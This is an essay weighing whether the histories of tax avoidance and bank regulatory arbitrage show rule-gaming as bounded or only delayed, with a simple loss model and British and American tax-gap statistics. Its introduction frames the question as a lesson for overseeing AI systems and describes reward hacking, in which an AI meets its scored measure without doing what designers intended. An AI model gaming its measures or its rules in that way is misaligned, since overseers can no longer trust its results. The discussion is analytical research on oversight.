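# Do the Histories of Tax Avoidance and Bank Regulation Show That Gaming Is Bounded or Only Delayed?

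## The two readings and what would tell them apart

Tax codes and bank regulations are written rules that cost money to obey. People subject to them have long looked for arrangements that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose, and officials have responded by rewriting the rules. Bonuses in the City of London, Britain's financial district, are a small example. British employers pay National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, on wages. Some began paying bonuses in gold bullion, which the rules did not treat as wages. The government extended the tax to gold bonuses in 1993. One company, NMB, then paid its directors bonuses in platinum sponge, a porous form of the metal, seven times between May 1994 and April 1997, according to a judgment on BAILII, a public archive of British court rulings.

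Ministers added gemstones and duty-unpaid liquor to the list in 1994, any asset with trading arrangements in 1995, and shares in the employer's own company in 1996, according to a written answer in Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament. In a statement in Hansard (2004), the government estimated that at least £1.5 billion a year in bonuses was still going through avoidance schemes, and promised to close the activity down "permanently". The GAAR Advisory Panel's *GAAR Panel opinion* (2017), an opinion under Britain's general anti-abuse rule, dealt with a scheme that used gold again. A company had bought about £300,000 of gold for its two directors, who sold it at once. The scheme relied on a condition missing from one clause of a 2011 law against disguised pay. The opinion went against the taxpayers.

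Officials acted against each of these routes in turn, and for 25 years people kept finding new ones. That history is consistent with two opposite conclusions. One is that gaming is bounded, meaning that it never goes away but the losses stay tolerable and the system survives. The other is that gaming is only delayed, meaning that each patch works for a while, but eventually someone finds a scheme that does serious damage. The question is which conclusion the longer records of tax and banking support, and whether it gives any reason for optimism about overseeing AI systems that search for loopholes harder than people do.

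### The terms and the players

Tax avoidance means arranging affairs to pay less tax than the law intended while claiming to stay within its letter. Tax evasion means illegally hiding or misreporting what one owes. HMRC's *No Safe Havens 2019*, a policy paper from Britain's tax authority, distinguishes both from tax planning, which means using a tax relief for the purpose Parliament intended, such as by saving in a pension. A tax shelter is a transaction, often sold by a promoter, whose main value is the tax it saves. The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and companies should in theory pay and the tax they actually pay, and it includes error and evasion as well as avoidance.

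The banking counterpart of avoidance is regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays the same. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) describes its target as the gap between what a transaction is economically and how the law treats it. The economist Kane (2012) gives a clear example in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*. The United States insures bank deposits up to a limit. A network called CDARS took deposits above the limit, split them into pieces small enough to qualify and swapped the pieces among its member banks, so a single depositor could get up to $50 million insured. This changed the insurer's position but hardly changed the depositor's. Much of the later history concerns a costlier rule, the capital requirement. It sets the minimum share of a bank's assets that its owners' money must fund,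 so that the owners absorb losses first.

The overseer is whoever sets and enforces the rule, whether a tax authority, a bank supervisor or the people training an AI system. Overseers usually respond only after people have started gaming the rule. *Is there a tax avoidance magic money tree?* (2024), from Tax Policy Associates, the British think tank run by the tax lawyer Dan Neidle, says HMRC is short of resources, has moved experienced staff to Brexit and pandemic work, and challenges avoidance structures years after their promoters have publicised them. Neidle's worst example is the loan scheme, in which an offshore trust "lends" workers their wages and never asks for the money back. These schemes were out of control by the time HMRC understood how common they were.

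An overseer can pass a patch, a rule change that closes a particular loophole, and hope that displacement (the share of the stopped gaming that reappears in another form) will be low. It can also do nothing. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, the security researcher Schneier points out that a loophole nobody blocks or approves slowly becomes normal practice, and that lobbying sometimes wins it legal approval afterwards.

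AI researchers care about this history because they face a similar problem, with AI systems in place of taxpayers and banks. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour, and the score only approximates what they want. A system that optimizes the score hard enough may end up reward hacking, which means scoring well on its training or test measure without doing what the designers wanted the measure to capture. Schneier expects any good machine-learning system to find such exploits, since only the rules constrain it and nobody can specify its goals completely. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* extends the worry to statutes, which it says will always have gaps that clever AIs will be good at finding. Yet societies have run on incomplete rules for centuries, so law is also a source of hope. Kolt and Caputo (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical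 AI*, propose using legal concepts as a structural blueprint for addressing problems of reliability and trust in AI. The history is reassuring only if it shows that gaming stayed tolerable for reasons that would also apply to AI systems.

### The case for each reading

The best support for the bounded reading in tax comes from Neidle. Tax Policy Associates' *What is tax avoidance?* (2023) says that almost no avoidance scheme works these days. British judges have disliked avoidance since the late 1990s and will usually find a way for the taxpayer to lose. One buyer of a building on Regent Street tried to save £2.6 million of stamp duty through an interaction between two sets of rules, and the Court of Appeal rejected the scheme in about two pages. A taxpayer who loses must pay the tax with interest, and possibly a penalty of up to the amount of the tax. If Neidle is right, the overseer does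 not have to foresee a scheme, because a court can defeat it afterwards by asking what Parliament intended. Neidle's view of the total also fits this claim. He doubts that all British tax avoidance comes to £6 billion a year, which would be well under 1% of the tax due.

Two things weaken this argument. First, Neidle concedes that promoters go on selling schemes that fail, because they collect their fees and wind up the business before HMRC arrives. The customer bears the loss in court, and the promoter still has a reason to sell. Second, the argument depends partly on how avoidance is defined. Buyers of commercial property routinely escape stamp duty by buying the company that owns the building, and Neidle classes this as normal planning because Parliament has knowingly left the route open. Under that definition, a loophole stops counting as avoidance once the overseer has tolerated it for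 long enough. People who want law to govern AI often hold a more cautious version of the bounded reading. They accept that some loopholes stay open and claim only that legal systems manage them, slowly and imperfectly.

Kane has argued the other side, for banks, over several decades. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, described a "regulatory dialectic" in which a rule provokes avoidance, avoidance provokes a new rule, and so on. If bank managers adapt more efficiently than the agencies that supervise them, faster change in technology and markets makes the banks respond sooner and the regulators later, until innovation can overwhelm the traditional rules. By 2012 Kane was writing that the authorities "will always be playing from behind" and that nobody can eliminate the resulting crises. Delay also gives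 avoidance tacit permission, because officials hesitate to roll back what everybody already uses. Kane saw something like a squatter's right in the size of the CDARS network, which more than 3,000 institutions had joined.

The argument is strong, but the difference in adaptive speed is a hypothesis in the 1981 paper, chosen to fit the pattern it explains. Kane also does not predict ruin, and argues that publicly exposing regulatory arbitrage can reduce the damage crises do.

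*Whack-a-Mole is Not a Winnable Game*, a 2026 essay by the blogger affablyevil, goes further than Kane. It divides the world into Designers, who write rules, and Players, who exploit them. Players can try anything, but Designers can only write and enforce particular rules. The essay argues that Designers cannot close a loophole before somebody finds it, because they would not have left it there if they could see it. Closing it does not reduce the Players' incentive to exploit the rules, so the rulebook keeps growing and the exploitation never ends.

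The main example is the American alternative minimum tax. In 1969 the Treasury Secretary told Congress that about 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax. Congress responded with an extra tax on the reliefs they had used, and had amended it at least 18 times by 2009. The second example is banking, where new rules followed the 2008 crisis, a partial rollback came in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The essay proposes changing the game itself, for instance by taxing land, which nobody can hide, or by making banks fund their lending with shareholders' money and long-term debt, so that depositors have no reason to run.

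The asymmetry between Designer and Player is real, but these examples are weaker evidence than the essay needs. The count of eighteen amendments doesn't measure how much money was lost. As the essay mentions, some of those amendments were passed because Congress had failed to index the tax to inflation, so it gradually reached middle-class families who were not gaming anything. Silicon Valley Bank failed after lobbyists had helped to loosen the rules, which illustrates political pressure more than loopholes. Land taxes can be gamed too, as the essay admits, since owners can work to get their land undervalued. And gaming can be bounded even if the overseer never wins for good, because the overseer can still collect nearly all the tax every year, indefinitely.

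### Three senses of "bounded"

Defining "bounded" resolves part of the disagreement. The word can have at least three meanings, and evidence for one is regularly presented as evidence for another.

- **Bounded share:** losses from gaming stay below some fixed fraction of what is at stake. If L is the year's loss and B the tax due that year (or the bank assets at risk), then L/B never exceeds some constant c. The claim has content only if c is small enough to live with.
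- **Bounded lifetime:** the overseer closes each scheme within a limited time, so that no scheme runs for more than, say, T years.
- **Recoverable damage:** no episode destroys the overseer's ability to repair the system afterwards.

None of these implies the others. For example, losses can grow even when schemes have a bounded lifetime. If every scheme ends within three years but promoters launch twice as many each year as before, the number running at any moment doubles, and so do losses unless the schemes get smaller.

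The Irish structures that American multinationals used suggest that the closing of a scheme may be weak evidence that gaming is bounded. The "Double Irish" let a company incorporated in Ireland count as resident elsewhere for tax. Ireland changed its residence rules in 2014 to end this, but companies incorporated before 2015 kept the old rules until the end of 2020 (ministerial answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, 2018). Some American advisers were pointing clients to replacements by late 2014, according to Christian Aid's *Impossible structures* (2017). One replacement, the "Single Malt", used Ireland's tax treaty with Malta to similar effect, and the two governments agreed in 2018 to shut it. Hubert (2022) reported in *The double malt* that both closures had left a gap, which the medical company Abbott Laboratories had used to pay about 4% tax on its profits from Covid-19 and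 other tests. The tax saving therefore outlived both schemes, even though each scheme, counted separately, appears to have had a bounded lifetime.

Britain's tax gap points the other way. According to HMRC's *Tax gaps*, it grew from £32.8 billion in 2005–06 to £59.2 billion in 2024–25, but the tax theoretically due rose from £438.2 billion to £924.4 billion, so the gap fell from about 7.5% to 6.4% of the tax due. Over the same years, loan schemes spread unchecked and gold schemes returned. A country can evidently pass a test based on this share while particular schemes run for a long time. TaxWatch, a campaign group, responded to the same release with the opposite headline, *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026). HMRC's measure also leaves out whatever the rules permit, as Tax Policy Associates note, so the Double Irish did not count towards the gap in the years when it worked best.

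The sense of "bounded" that matters most for AI is that the damage is recoverable, and this is also the hardest sense to judge from a trend. Banks looked safe on most yearly measures before 2008, when many checks failed together. The losses exceeded any modest limit, but the damage was recoverable because governments kept enough power to rescue the banks and write new rules.

### What each reading predicts

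Under both readings, regulators will keep patching schemes and new schemes will keep replacing them, so another example of this sequence favours neither reading. The readings differ in the quantities they predict.

| | If gaming is bounded | If gaming is only delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in losses | Flat or falling as a share of what is at stake, even while the amount grows | Rising as a share, or low for years and then jumping |
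| Time to closure | Steady or shorter as overseers learn | Longer as schemes grow more complex, with closure coming after the damage |
| Displacement | Partial: each patch removes a good part of the gaming for good | Close to complete: most of it returns in another form |
| Worst episode | A modest multiple of an ordinary bad year, with the overseer's powers intact | Larger than many quiet years together, with several safeguards failing at once |

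The bonus story doesn't show how much avoidance the patches ended and how much they displaced. The government expected its 1994 measures to end the avoidance of about £75 million of National Insurance, according to Hansard's *Bonus payments*. Ten years later ministers were worrying about £1.5 billion of bonuses. These figures aren't comparable, because the first counts contributions avoided and the second counts the bonuses themselves, and City pay had changed in between. Nobody knows how much of the £75 million employers started to pay and how much they still avoided by giving bonuses in forms such as platinum and carpets. The minister who listed the patches in 1997 admitted that changes in behaviour made precise long-term estimates of the savings unreliable. Finding out would require comparing people affected by a patch with similar people who were not.

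The worst episode raises a different difficulty, because quiet years provide little evidence about it. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year and independent of earlier years, a system with a 14% annual chance would still go twenty years without one about one time in twenty. Twenty quiet years therefore cannot exclude a chance that high by the usual 95% standard of evidence. Assuming a constant chance is also optimistic if Kane is right about speed, since the danger would then grow as the environment changes faster. Both readings predict a long calm, the delayed one only until a disaster ends it, so choosing between them requires knowing what is holding the losses down.

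## Theory: when closing loopholes keeps losses in check

A small model makes it easier to see what could hold the losses down. It is only an illustration, with made-up figures. Suppose promoters launch a new tax schemes a year. Each scheme runs for T years before the overseer closes it, and costs the government v a year while it runs. Once the first T years have passed, closures keep pace with launches, so a × T schemes are running at any moment and the yearly loss is

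L = a × T × v

If promoters launch 10 schemes a year, the overseer takes four years to close each one, and each open scheme costs the government £50 million a year, then 40 schemes are always running and the government loses £2 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of the tax due in Britain in 2024–25. The loss stays constant even though promoters never stop inventing schemes and the overseer never gets ahead of them.

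If promoters instead launch 100 schemes a year, the loss rises to £20 billion unless the overseer cuts the time to closure from four years to about five months. In that time, officials would have to notice a scheme, understand it, draft a patch and get it into law.

Steady growth in launches can do the same damage more slowly. British tax due grew by about 4% a year between 2005–06 and 2024–25. If launches grew by 10% a year while T and v stayed constant, losses as a share of tax due would double about every 12 years.

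### Displacement and the rare large scheme

So far we have assumed that closed schemes never return. Suppose instead that a share d of them return immediately in another form, and that each is the same size as before and lasts another T years. Each original idea then produces an average of 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) schemes, and the steady loss becomes a × T × v / (1 − d).

| Case (each scheme costs £50 million a year) | Launches a year | Years to closure | Displacement | Yearly loss |
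|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | None | £2 billion |
| More invention | 100 | 4 | None | £20 billion |
| More invention, faster closure | 100 | 0.4 | None | £2 billion |
| Half of closed schemes return | 10 | 4 | 50% | £4 billion |
| Most closed schemes return | 10 | 4 | 90% | £20 billion |
| All closed schemes return | 10 | 4 | 100% | No steady level: £500 million higher each year |

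When displacement is complete, closing schemes faster doesn't reduce the loss at all. Every closed scheme has an immediate successor, so speed only makes taxpayers move more often. (That may still matter if moving is expensive.)

Yearly losses under 90% and 100% displacement eventually differ greatly, but they stay close for a long time. If there were no schemes at the start, the yearly loss after ten years would be £4.6 billion with 90% displacement and £5 billion with 100%. After forty years, it would be £13 billion and £20 billion respectively. Someone with ten years of ordinary, noisy tax data would be very unlikely to tell the two cases apart.

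Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a disastrous scheme that costs £200 billion. Averaged over many years, this adds £4 billion a year to the losses in the starting case. The total of £6 billion is still below 1% of the tax due, so the system passes the test of a bounded share. Whether the overseer can recover from such a scheme depends on its reserves, meaning the money to cover the loss and the staff, courts and political support needed to write new rules. An overseer with reserves worth £300 billion can recover and go back to losing £2 billion a year, but one with £100 billion can't.

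If the yearly chance of disaster stays at 2%, the second overseer has about a 13% chance of getting through a century, and over a long enough period ruin is practically certain. It has a real prospect of escaping for good only if the yearly chance shrinks quickly. If that chance halved every decade, the overseer would have about a two-in-three chance of never meeting the disaster.

Both readings of the history are therefore versions of this model. Gaming is bounded if much of it ends when a scheme closes, launches grow no faster than the tax base (with T and v steady), and the reserves exceed the worst loss. It is only delayed if displacement is close to complete, closure keeps getting slower, or a loss larger than the reserves remains possible. The dispute is therefore about what sets these values, which lawyers and economists have theories about.

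### Why the overseer is slow

Kane's regulatory dialectic is a theory about a and T. It follows Hegel's pattern of thesis, antithesis and synthesis, so each settlement becomes the next rule that somebody attacks. The industry responds quickly, with lobbying and disinformation as well as avoidance, while new regulation usually takes a long time. Kane concludes that the game has "no stationary equilibrium", which amounts to denying that a and T stay constant.

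In the 1981 version of Kane's theory, faster change speeds up the banks and slows down the regulators. In the model, this means that the launch rate a and the time to closure T rise together, and their effects multiply. If launches double to 20 a year and the time to closure rises from four years to six, the loss triples to £6 billion.

Officials are slow partly for legal reasons. Kane compares regulators with parents, who can punish a child's clever avoidance afterwards as though it were disobedience. Officials in a democracy have much less freedom to do that, because the firms they regulate can appeal and can help vote in a friendlier government. Short terms in office also make temporary fixes attractive.

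An agency's response also depends on its own interests. According to Kane, in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, an agency gains budget and standing when the firms it regulates win business as a group, and loses political support when business shifts sharply among them. An innovation that advances one of these aims at the expense of the other slows the agency down. Kane's example is the American ceiling on the interest banks could pay depositors. Between 1970 and 1973, regulators lifted it for large certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term deposit, because this helped big banks and seemed to threaten no other deposit-taker in the short run. In the longer run, it encouraged money market funds, which pooled small savers' money and put it into the large certificates. Bank regulators might have liked to restrict the funds, but the Securities and Exchange Commission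 oversaw them and fought the bank regulators' attempts to get that power.

*Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* blames procedure more than motive. It contrasts fast-moving finance with rulemaking that is slow, deliberative and based on too much optimism about how well anyone understands the financial system. If that is right, replacing self-interested officials with public-spirited ones would shorten T only somewhat.

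Delay is compatible with either reading as long as regulators eventually close the loophole. Eichengreen (2021) retells an old parable in which banks are greyhounds and regulators are bloodhounds, slow but faithful to the trail. If regulators always arrive four years late, the loss is the £2 billion of the starting case. Eichengreen worries that regulators may lose track of digital finance altogether, in which case T has no upper limit.

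Macroeconomic Resilience's *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency-Resilience Tradeoff* quotes a more pessimistic argument from the economist Arnold Kling. He argues that firms keep pushing to amend the rules and keep finding practices that follow their letter but violate their spirit, so that "over time the regime's ability to prevent crises degrades". In the model, this means that the yearly chance of disaster rises, whereas lasting safety requires it to fall. Kane (1999), in *How Offshore Financial Competition Disciplines Exit Resistence by Incentive-Conflicted Bank Regulators*, sees crises as informative because they expose and discredit bad ways of regulating banks. On that view, a crisis can speed up repair, but it is a harmful way to learn and works only if the overseer has the reserves to act on the lesson.

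Kane's theory explains why T might be long, but it doesn't establish that T must keep growing, and some of his own work gives a reason why it might not. His chapter on financial services argues that competition among overlapping regulators makes them adapt faster, since firms can move to a better regulator and the worse one loses budget. The chapter also complicates v, because avoiding a rule is a loss to society only to the extent that the rule was doing some good. American law had long kept banks, insurers and securities firms apart, and Kane thought that getting around that separation partly saved real resources.

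### What avoidance costs the avoider

The model treats *a* as given, but promoters choose whether to launch a scheme. According to Kane, a restriction holds only if getting around it costs a firm more than the extra profit it would earn by doing so. Kane thought that technology had been lowering that cost for twenty years, so that rules had stopped binding even though few of them had been repealed.

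The same condition helps the overseer somewhat. Suppose a scheme saves its users £50 million a year and costs £30 million to design, sell and set up. If it runs for four years, it saves £200 million and is well worth launching. If the overseer closes it after five months, it saves about £20 million, so anyone who expects that has no financial reason to launch it. Faster closure can therefore reduce a as well as T. The argument is weaker for the promoters Neidle describes, who make money even when a scheme fails.

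In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy where an asset is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet and the profit is gone. Partnoy points out that competition does not remove the profit from regulatory arbitrage, because two deals with the same economic substance keep different prices for as long as the law burdens them differently. A loophole is just as valuable to the next company after a thousand others have used it. Any limit on gaming therefore has to come from the overseer or from the costs of gaming.

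The law professor Victor Fleischer set out to catalogue those costs in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) asks why firms don't engage in more arbitrage given the benefits. It lists the constraints Fleischer identified: transaction costs and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints.

The bonus schemes in the City of London illustrate most of them. A director who receives a bonus in platinum sponge has to find a buyer, which is a transaction cost. The law may require a real change, so that the director owns the metal and bears the risk that its price falls. An accountant may refuse to put their name to the arrangement for fear of losing clients or a licence, and some directors would find the scheme shabby. A scheme that reaches the newspapers may provoke Parliament. All of these lower a without anyone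 closing a particular scheme, and they could help explain why gaming stayed tolerable even when overseers were slow.

How well these constraints limit gaming depends on who does it. Fleischer's article associates regulatory arbitrage with people who are rich, sophisticated, well advised and politically connected, for whom several of the constraints are presumably weak. Nabilou (2017) makes a similar point about hedge funds, which have less reputation to lose than mainstream financial institutions and benefit from broad exemptions for private investors. Both factors make arbitrage easier and more likely. A rule that most firms find too troublesome to avoid can still fail if business can move to the few that do avoid it. The average strength of the constraints therefore matters less than their strength for the least constrained player and how much money that player can attract.

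These costs also depend on the period. Advisers' fees and scruples limit avoidance only while people need advisers to avoid tax, and the model does not settle whether AI changes that.

### Precise rules and broad standards

An overseer can also change whether it writes rules or standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, for example by fixing the tax rate on assets held for less than a year. With a standard, a judge or official supplies the content afterwards, for example by deciding whether a deal was abusive. Kaplow treats the law's level of detail as a separate matter, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated.

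Rules guide people well because people can easily find out what they require. It makes sense to define the treatment of common transactions once, in advance, but doing the same for rare ones seems wasteful, and a drafter might reasonably leave them out. A rule may handle 999 in every 1,000 transactions correctly when it is drafted, but once it is public, anyone with enough tax at stake has a reason to turn their own transaction into the one that it gets wrong. Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, a reply to the law professor David Weisbach, reports Weisbach's point that the uncommon becomes common. In Levmore's words, "Slightly underinclusive rules become grotesquely so." Any estimate of a rule's coverage based on behaviour from before the rule will therefore be too high.

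Weisbach proposes backing up the precise rules with a vague standard against abuse, and Levmore accepts this remedy. The American economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to deals that change little besides the tax bill, is one such standard. It gives officials some of the power that Kane's parents have. A patch usually stops a scheme only from the day the patch takes effect, whereas a court applying a standard can also make taxpayers pay the tax they avoided in earlier years. If the authority eventually recovered three-quarters of what each scheme had saved, the £2 billion loss in the starting case would fall to £500 million with no change in a or T, ignoring the delay in payment. The prospect of losing in court should also deter some taxpayers, which lowers a.

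One objection is that people can't plan around a law whose content is settled only after they have acted. Honest businesses may give up legitimate deals to avoid crossing a line they can't see, and may spend heavily on legal advice. Levmore acknowledges that officials who move second may also be tempted to shape the law to raise more revenue. The courts' record lends the objection some support. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi describes American anti-abuse doctrines as tests in which courts weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but ignore the tax statute itself. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which leads to inconsistency and confusion. Choi wants to keep the doctrines but treat them as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut.

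Levmore's answer is the safe harbour, a precise rule that guarantees a result to anyone who stays inside it. For example, the law might guarantee that a merger is tax-free if the old shareholders receive more than half of their payment in new shares. A deal outside the harbour may still qualify, but its designers have to argue that it does. An airline does much the same when it guarantees a seat to passengers who check in fifteen minutes early and makes no promise to the rest. Most taxpayers can stay well inside the harbour, so the uncertainty mainly affects people near the edge, many of whom have chosen to be there.

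This seems to me too quick for businesses whose ordinary deals are unusual, but for most taxpayers it is a good answer.

Levmore also suggests a stranger idea, the "double blind" rule. The government would write a precise rule in advance but keep part of it secret. It might announce that a lower tax rate applies to assets held for longer than some period between three months and five years, and reveal the period only after the tax year ends. Taxpayers couldn't plan around the exact cutoff, and officials couldn't set it to catch particular taxpayers. Anyone who held an asset for five years would be safe. Levmore offers this as an experiment worth trying and doesn't claim that it is in wide use.

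Standards also become easier to game as courts apply them. Levmore notes that judges who apply a vague statute gradually turn it into rules, or at least into safe harbours. Honest taxpayers learn more about where they stand from each judgment, but so do promoters looking for what they can get away with. A standard that resisted gaming when it was new may therefore need renewing after enough cases have clarified it.

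Blunt rules are a third option. Daniel Tarullo, a banking scholar who later became a governor of the Federal Reserve, wrote of securitization (the bundling of loans into tradable securities) that innovation "quickly and repeatedly" overtook efforts to plug the gaps. One of his main recommendations was a simple leverage ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its total assets and ignores how risky each asset is, so a bank gains nothing by relabelling a risky asset as safe. Macroeconomic Resilience objects that blanket capital requirements of 25% and a ban on all bonuses would make banking more resilient but would be grossly inefficient. L doesn't include the activity lost to such rules, because that loss falls on everyone the rules cover, including banks that were never going to game them. An overseer can nearly always reduce gaming this way if it accepts enough lost activity.

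### Gamers stronger than any on record

Past data can supply values for a, T, v and d, but only for the gamers and overseers who existed. Suppose two tax authorities have each faced 10 new schemes a year for decades and closed each one after four years. One has enough investigators and court time to close 12 schemes a year, and the other could close 200. Their records don't show this difference because neither has ever faced more than 10 new schemes in a year.

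If launches rise to 100 a year, the larger authority may still close each scheme in four years, and its yearly loss would then level off at £20 billion. The smaller authority would fall behind by 88 schemes a year, adding £4.4 billion to its yearly loss each year until something else changes. A long, stable history before the increase would not have revealed this difference between them.

Tax authorities similarly learn about the schemes that people launch, but very little about those dropped because the design would have cost slightly more than the tax it saved. If design costs halved, launches might rise from 10 a year to 12, or to 1,000, depending on how many of the dropped schemes would then save more than they cost. Nobody has counted these schemes, and the tax gap doesn't include them because they have never cost the government anything.

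## National statistics: revenue and the tax gap over time

Governments publish figures for only one of the three senses of "bounded", the bounded share. The tax gap as a percentage of tax due approximates this share, so a long series should show whether losses have stayed below a tolerable limit. The tax gap is an imperfect measure of gaming because it mixes avoidance with fraud, carelessness and unpaid bills, and because estimates depend on officials' ability to find what taxpayers have hidden.

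### The British series

Britain's tax gap fell from 7.5% of tax due in 2005–06 to 6.4% in 2024–25, but not steadily. It reached a low of 5.2% in 2017–18, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. About half of that improvement had been reversed by 2024–25.

The total also combines taxes that moved in different directions. The gap for VAT, a tax on sales, fell from 14.1% to 6.6% over the whole period, according to HMRC's *1. Tax gaps* (2026). The gap for excise duties fell from 8.3% to 5.5%. The combined gap for income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax rose from 4.5% to 5.3% by 2013–14 and then fell to 4.0%. The corporation tax gap rose from 15.6% in 2019–20 to 18.1% in 2024–25.

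The fall in the VAT gap accounts for all of the long-run improvement in the overall tax gap. The VAT gap makes up a fifth of the latest overall gap, or about £12 billion. If it had stayed at 14.1%, HMRC would have lost roughly £13 billion more, and the overall gap would be nearly 8%, slightly higher than at the start.

Corporation tax matters more for the argument about gaming, since large companies can afford the best advisers. HMRC's *5. Tax gaps* (2026) divides the 2024–25 estimate by size of company:

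| Companies | Gap before HMRC's checks | Recovered through checks | Final gap, including unpaid bills | Final gap as a share of tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £17.1 billion | £0.2 billion | £17.3 billion | 44.6% |
| Mid-sized | £1.4 billion | £0.2 billion | £1.5 billion | 5.9% |
| Large | £4.9 billion | £2.7 billion | £2.3 billion | 4.3% |

HMRC recovers more than half of the tax that large companies initially underpay, but only about 1% for small companies. The tax gap for large companies fell from 8.7% in 2005–06 to 3.0% in 2017–18, then rose to 4.3%. Most of the recent growth in the tax gap comes from small companies, whose gap rose from 24.3% to 42.4% between 2018–19 and 2021–22.

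Much of the small-company gap is probably not gaming. HMRC cannot reliably divide it by cause, but *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (HMRC, 2026) attributes 35% of the gap across all taxes to failure to take reasonable care, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. The companies best equipped to exploit the rules have a fairly small gap that has halved in two decades. Within the limits of what the tax gap measures, this is good evidence that gaming is bounded.

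### Revisions larger than the trend

HMRC first estimated the tax gap for 2022–23 at 4.8%, then raised the estimate to 5.7% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026. These revisions added 1.8 percentage points to the estimate for a single year, more than the 1.1-point fall in the gap since 2005–06. HMRC also raised its estimate for 2023–24 from 5.3% to 6.0%.

The main reason was that new random checks on small companies turned up more unpaid tax than HMRC had forecast. According to TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026), HMRC's estimate for small companies' corporation tax rests on only 337 returns and ranges from £9 billion to £23 billion. With everything else held constant, that range would put the overall British gap between about 5.6% and 7.0%. Other parts of the total are also uncertain. TaxWatch's *The gap in the Tax Gap* counted 24 components that HMRC had rated for uncertainty, 15 of them "high"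 or "very high".

HMRC warns that its figures for small companies before 2019–20 may be too low, because officers have since become better at carrying out and recording checks. In the random checks, the proportion of small companies that had under-declared their tax rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 55% in 2022–23. HMRC cannot separate better measurement from worse behaviour, but honesty is unlikely to have fallen that quickly, even with a pandemic in between, so better detection probably explains a good part of the rise. If HMRC raises the early figures, the recent increase will be smaller and the long-run fall larger.

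TaxWatch is more pessimistic. It points out that the published gap has been rising since 2017–18 and that HMRC almost always revises earlier years upwards, so the latest figure may well grow. It also complains that HMRC has stopped publishing the gap as a percentage of tax due for each group of taxpayers, which makes it harder to see whose compliance is getting worse. In response to the general criticism, HMRC's policy director said that the gap had probably been broadly stable in recent years, after allowing for better measurement. TaxWatch replies that HMRC has not explained the coming corrections in detail, and that HMRC had already adjusted the earlier figures to make them comparable.

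The available evidence doesn't show whether Britain's tax gap is slowly falling or slowly rising, but the dispute is over only a percentage point or two. If 10% of tax due is a tolerable limit, the gap has stayed within it in all twenty years of HMRC's series.

Keeping the tax gap flat takes more work each year. Turner and Garrett (2025), in *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies*, describe how HMRC projects the gap for the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster. HMRC assumes that the gap will stay flat, before any new measures, if the money it brings in through compliance work rises from £32.6 billion in 2023–24 to £46.3 billion in 2029–30. Some of the increase should come automatically, because each case is worth more as incomes grow. More than half has to come from handling more taxpayers, which HMRC plans to do by raising productivity instead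 of adding staff. A tax authority with a flat gap could therefore have plenty of spare capacity or be only just keeping up.

### The American series

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, publishes two versions of the tax gap. The gross gap is the tax that people and companies fail to pay on time, and the net gap is what remains after late payments and enforcement. For tax year 2022, the latest available, IRS (2024) estimates a gross gap of $696 billion and a net gap of $606 billion. The net gap was 13.1% of the tax owed, or 2.3% of GDP, according to the *Primer* by CRFB, a think tank that campaigns for lower deficits. These percentages are not comparable with Britain's, because the two countries' tax authorities collect different taxes and estimate their losses differently.

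The US tax gap looks flat as a share of tax owed. Taxpayers failed to pay about 15% of their tax on time in both 2014–16 and 2022. The gross gap grew by $200 billion between those periods, about as fast as the economy. *New IRS Tax Gap Estimate*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that the share paid on time was slightly higher in 2022 than two decades earlier.

But the IRS partly assumes this stability. Its tax gap estimate for 2022 relies largely on audits of returns from 2014–16. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* (2023) explains that the projections generally assume taxpayers kept under-reporting at the same rates. Under-reporting makes up 77% of the 2022 gap. If taxpayers had discovered a very profitable new way to under-report in 2018, it would hardly have changed the published figure.

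The audits are also weakest where gaming is likely to be strongest. Research by the economist John Guyton and colleagues, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, looked at people who reported foreign bank accounts after a change in policy. Some of them had recently been examined in the IRS's research audits, which missed offshore wealth in 93% of those cases.

The tax gap estimate for 2022 was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The IRS was due to publish an estimate for 2023 in autumn 2025, but its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, questioned how useful the estimates were and began a review of how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, accepts that a review may be worthwhile but argues that it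 should not delay the release. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration had held the estimate back.

The timing is bad because the IRS has also been losing staff. *A Diminished IRS May Be Costing the US Billions* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reported an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, that cutting about 28,000 workers would save $45 billion over ten years but lose $643 billion in revenue. IRS officials expect technology to make up for the missing staff. An estimate for 2023 would have given a baseline from just before the cuts, although it could not have settled that disagreement.

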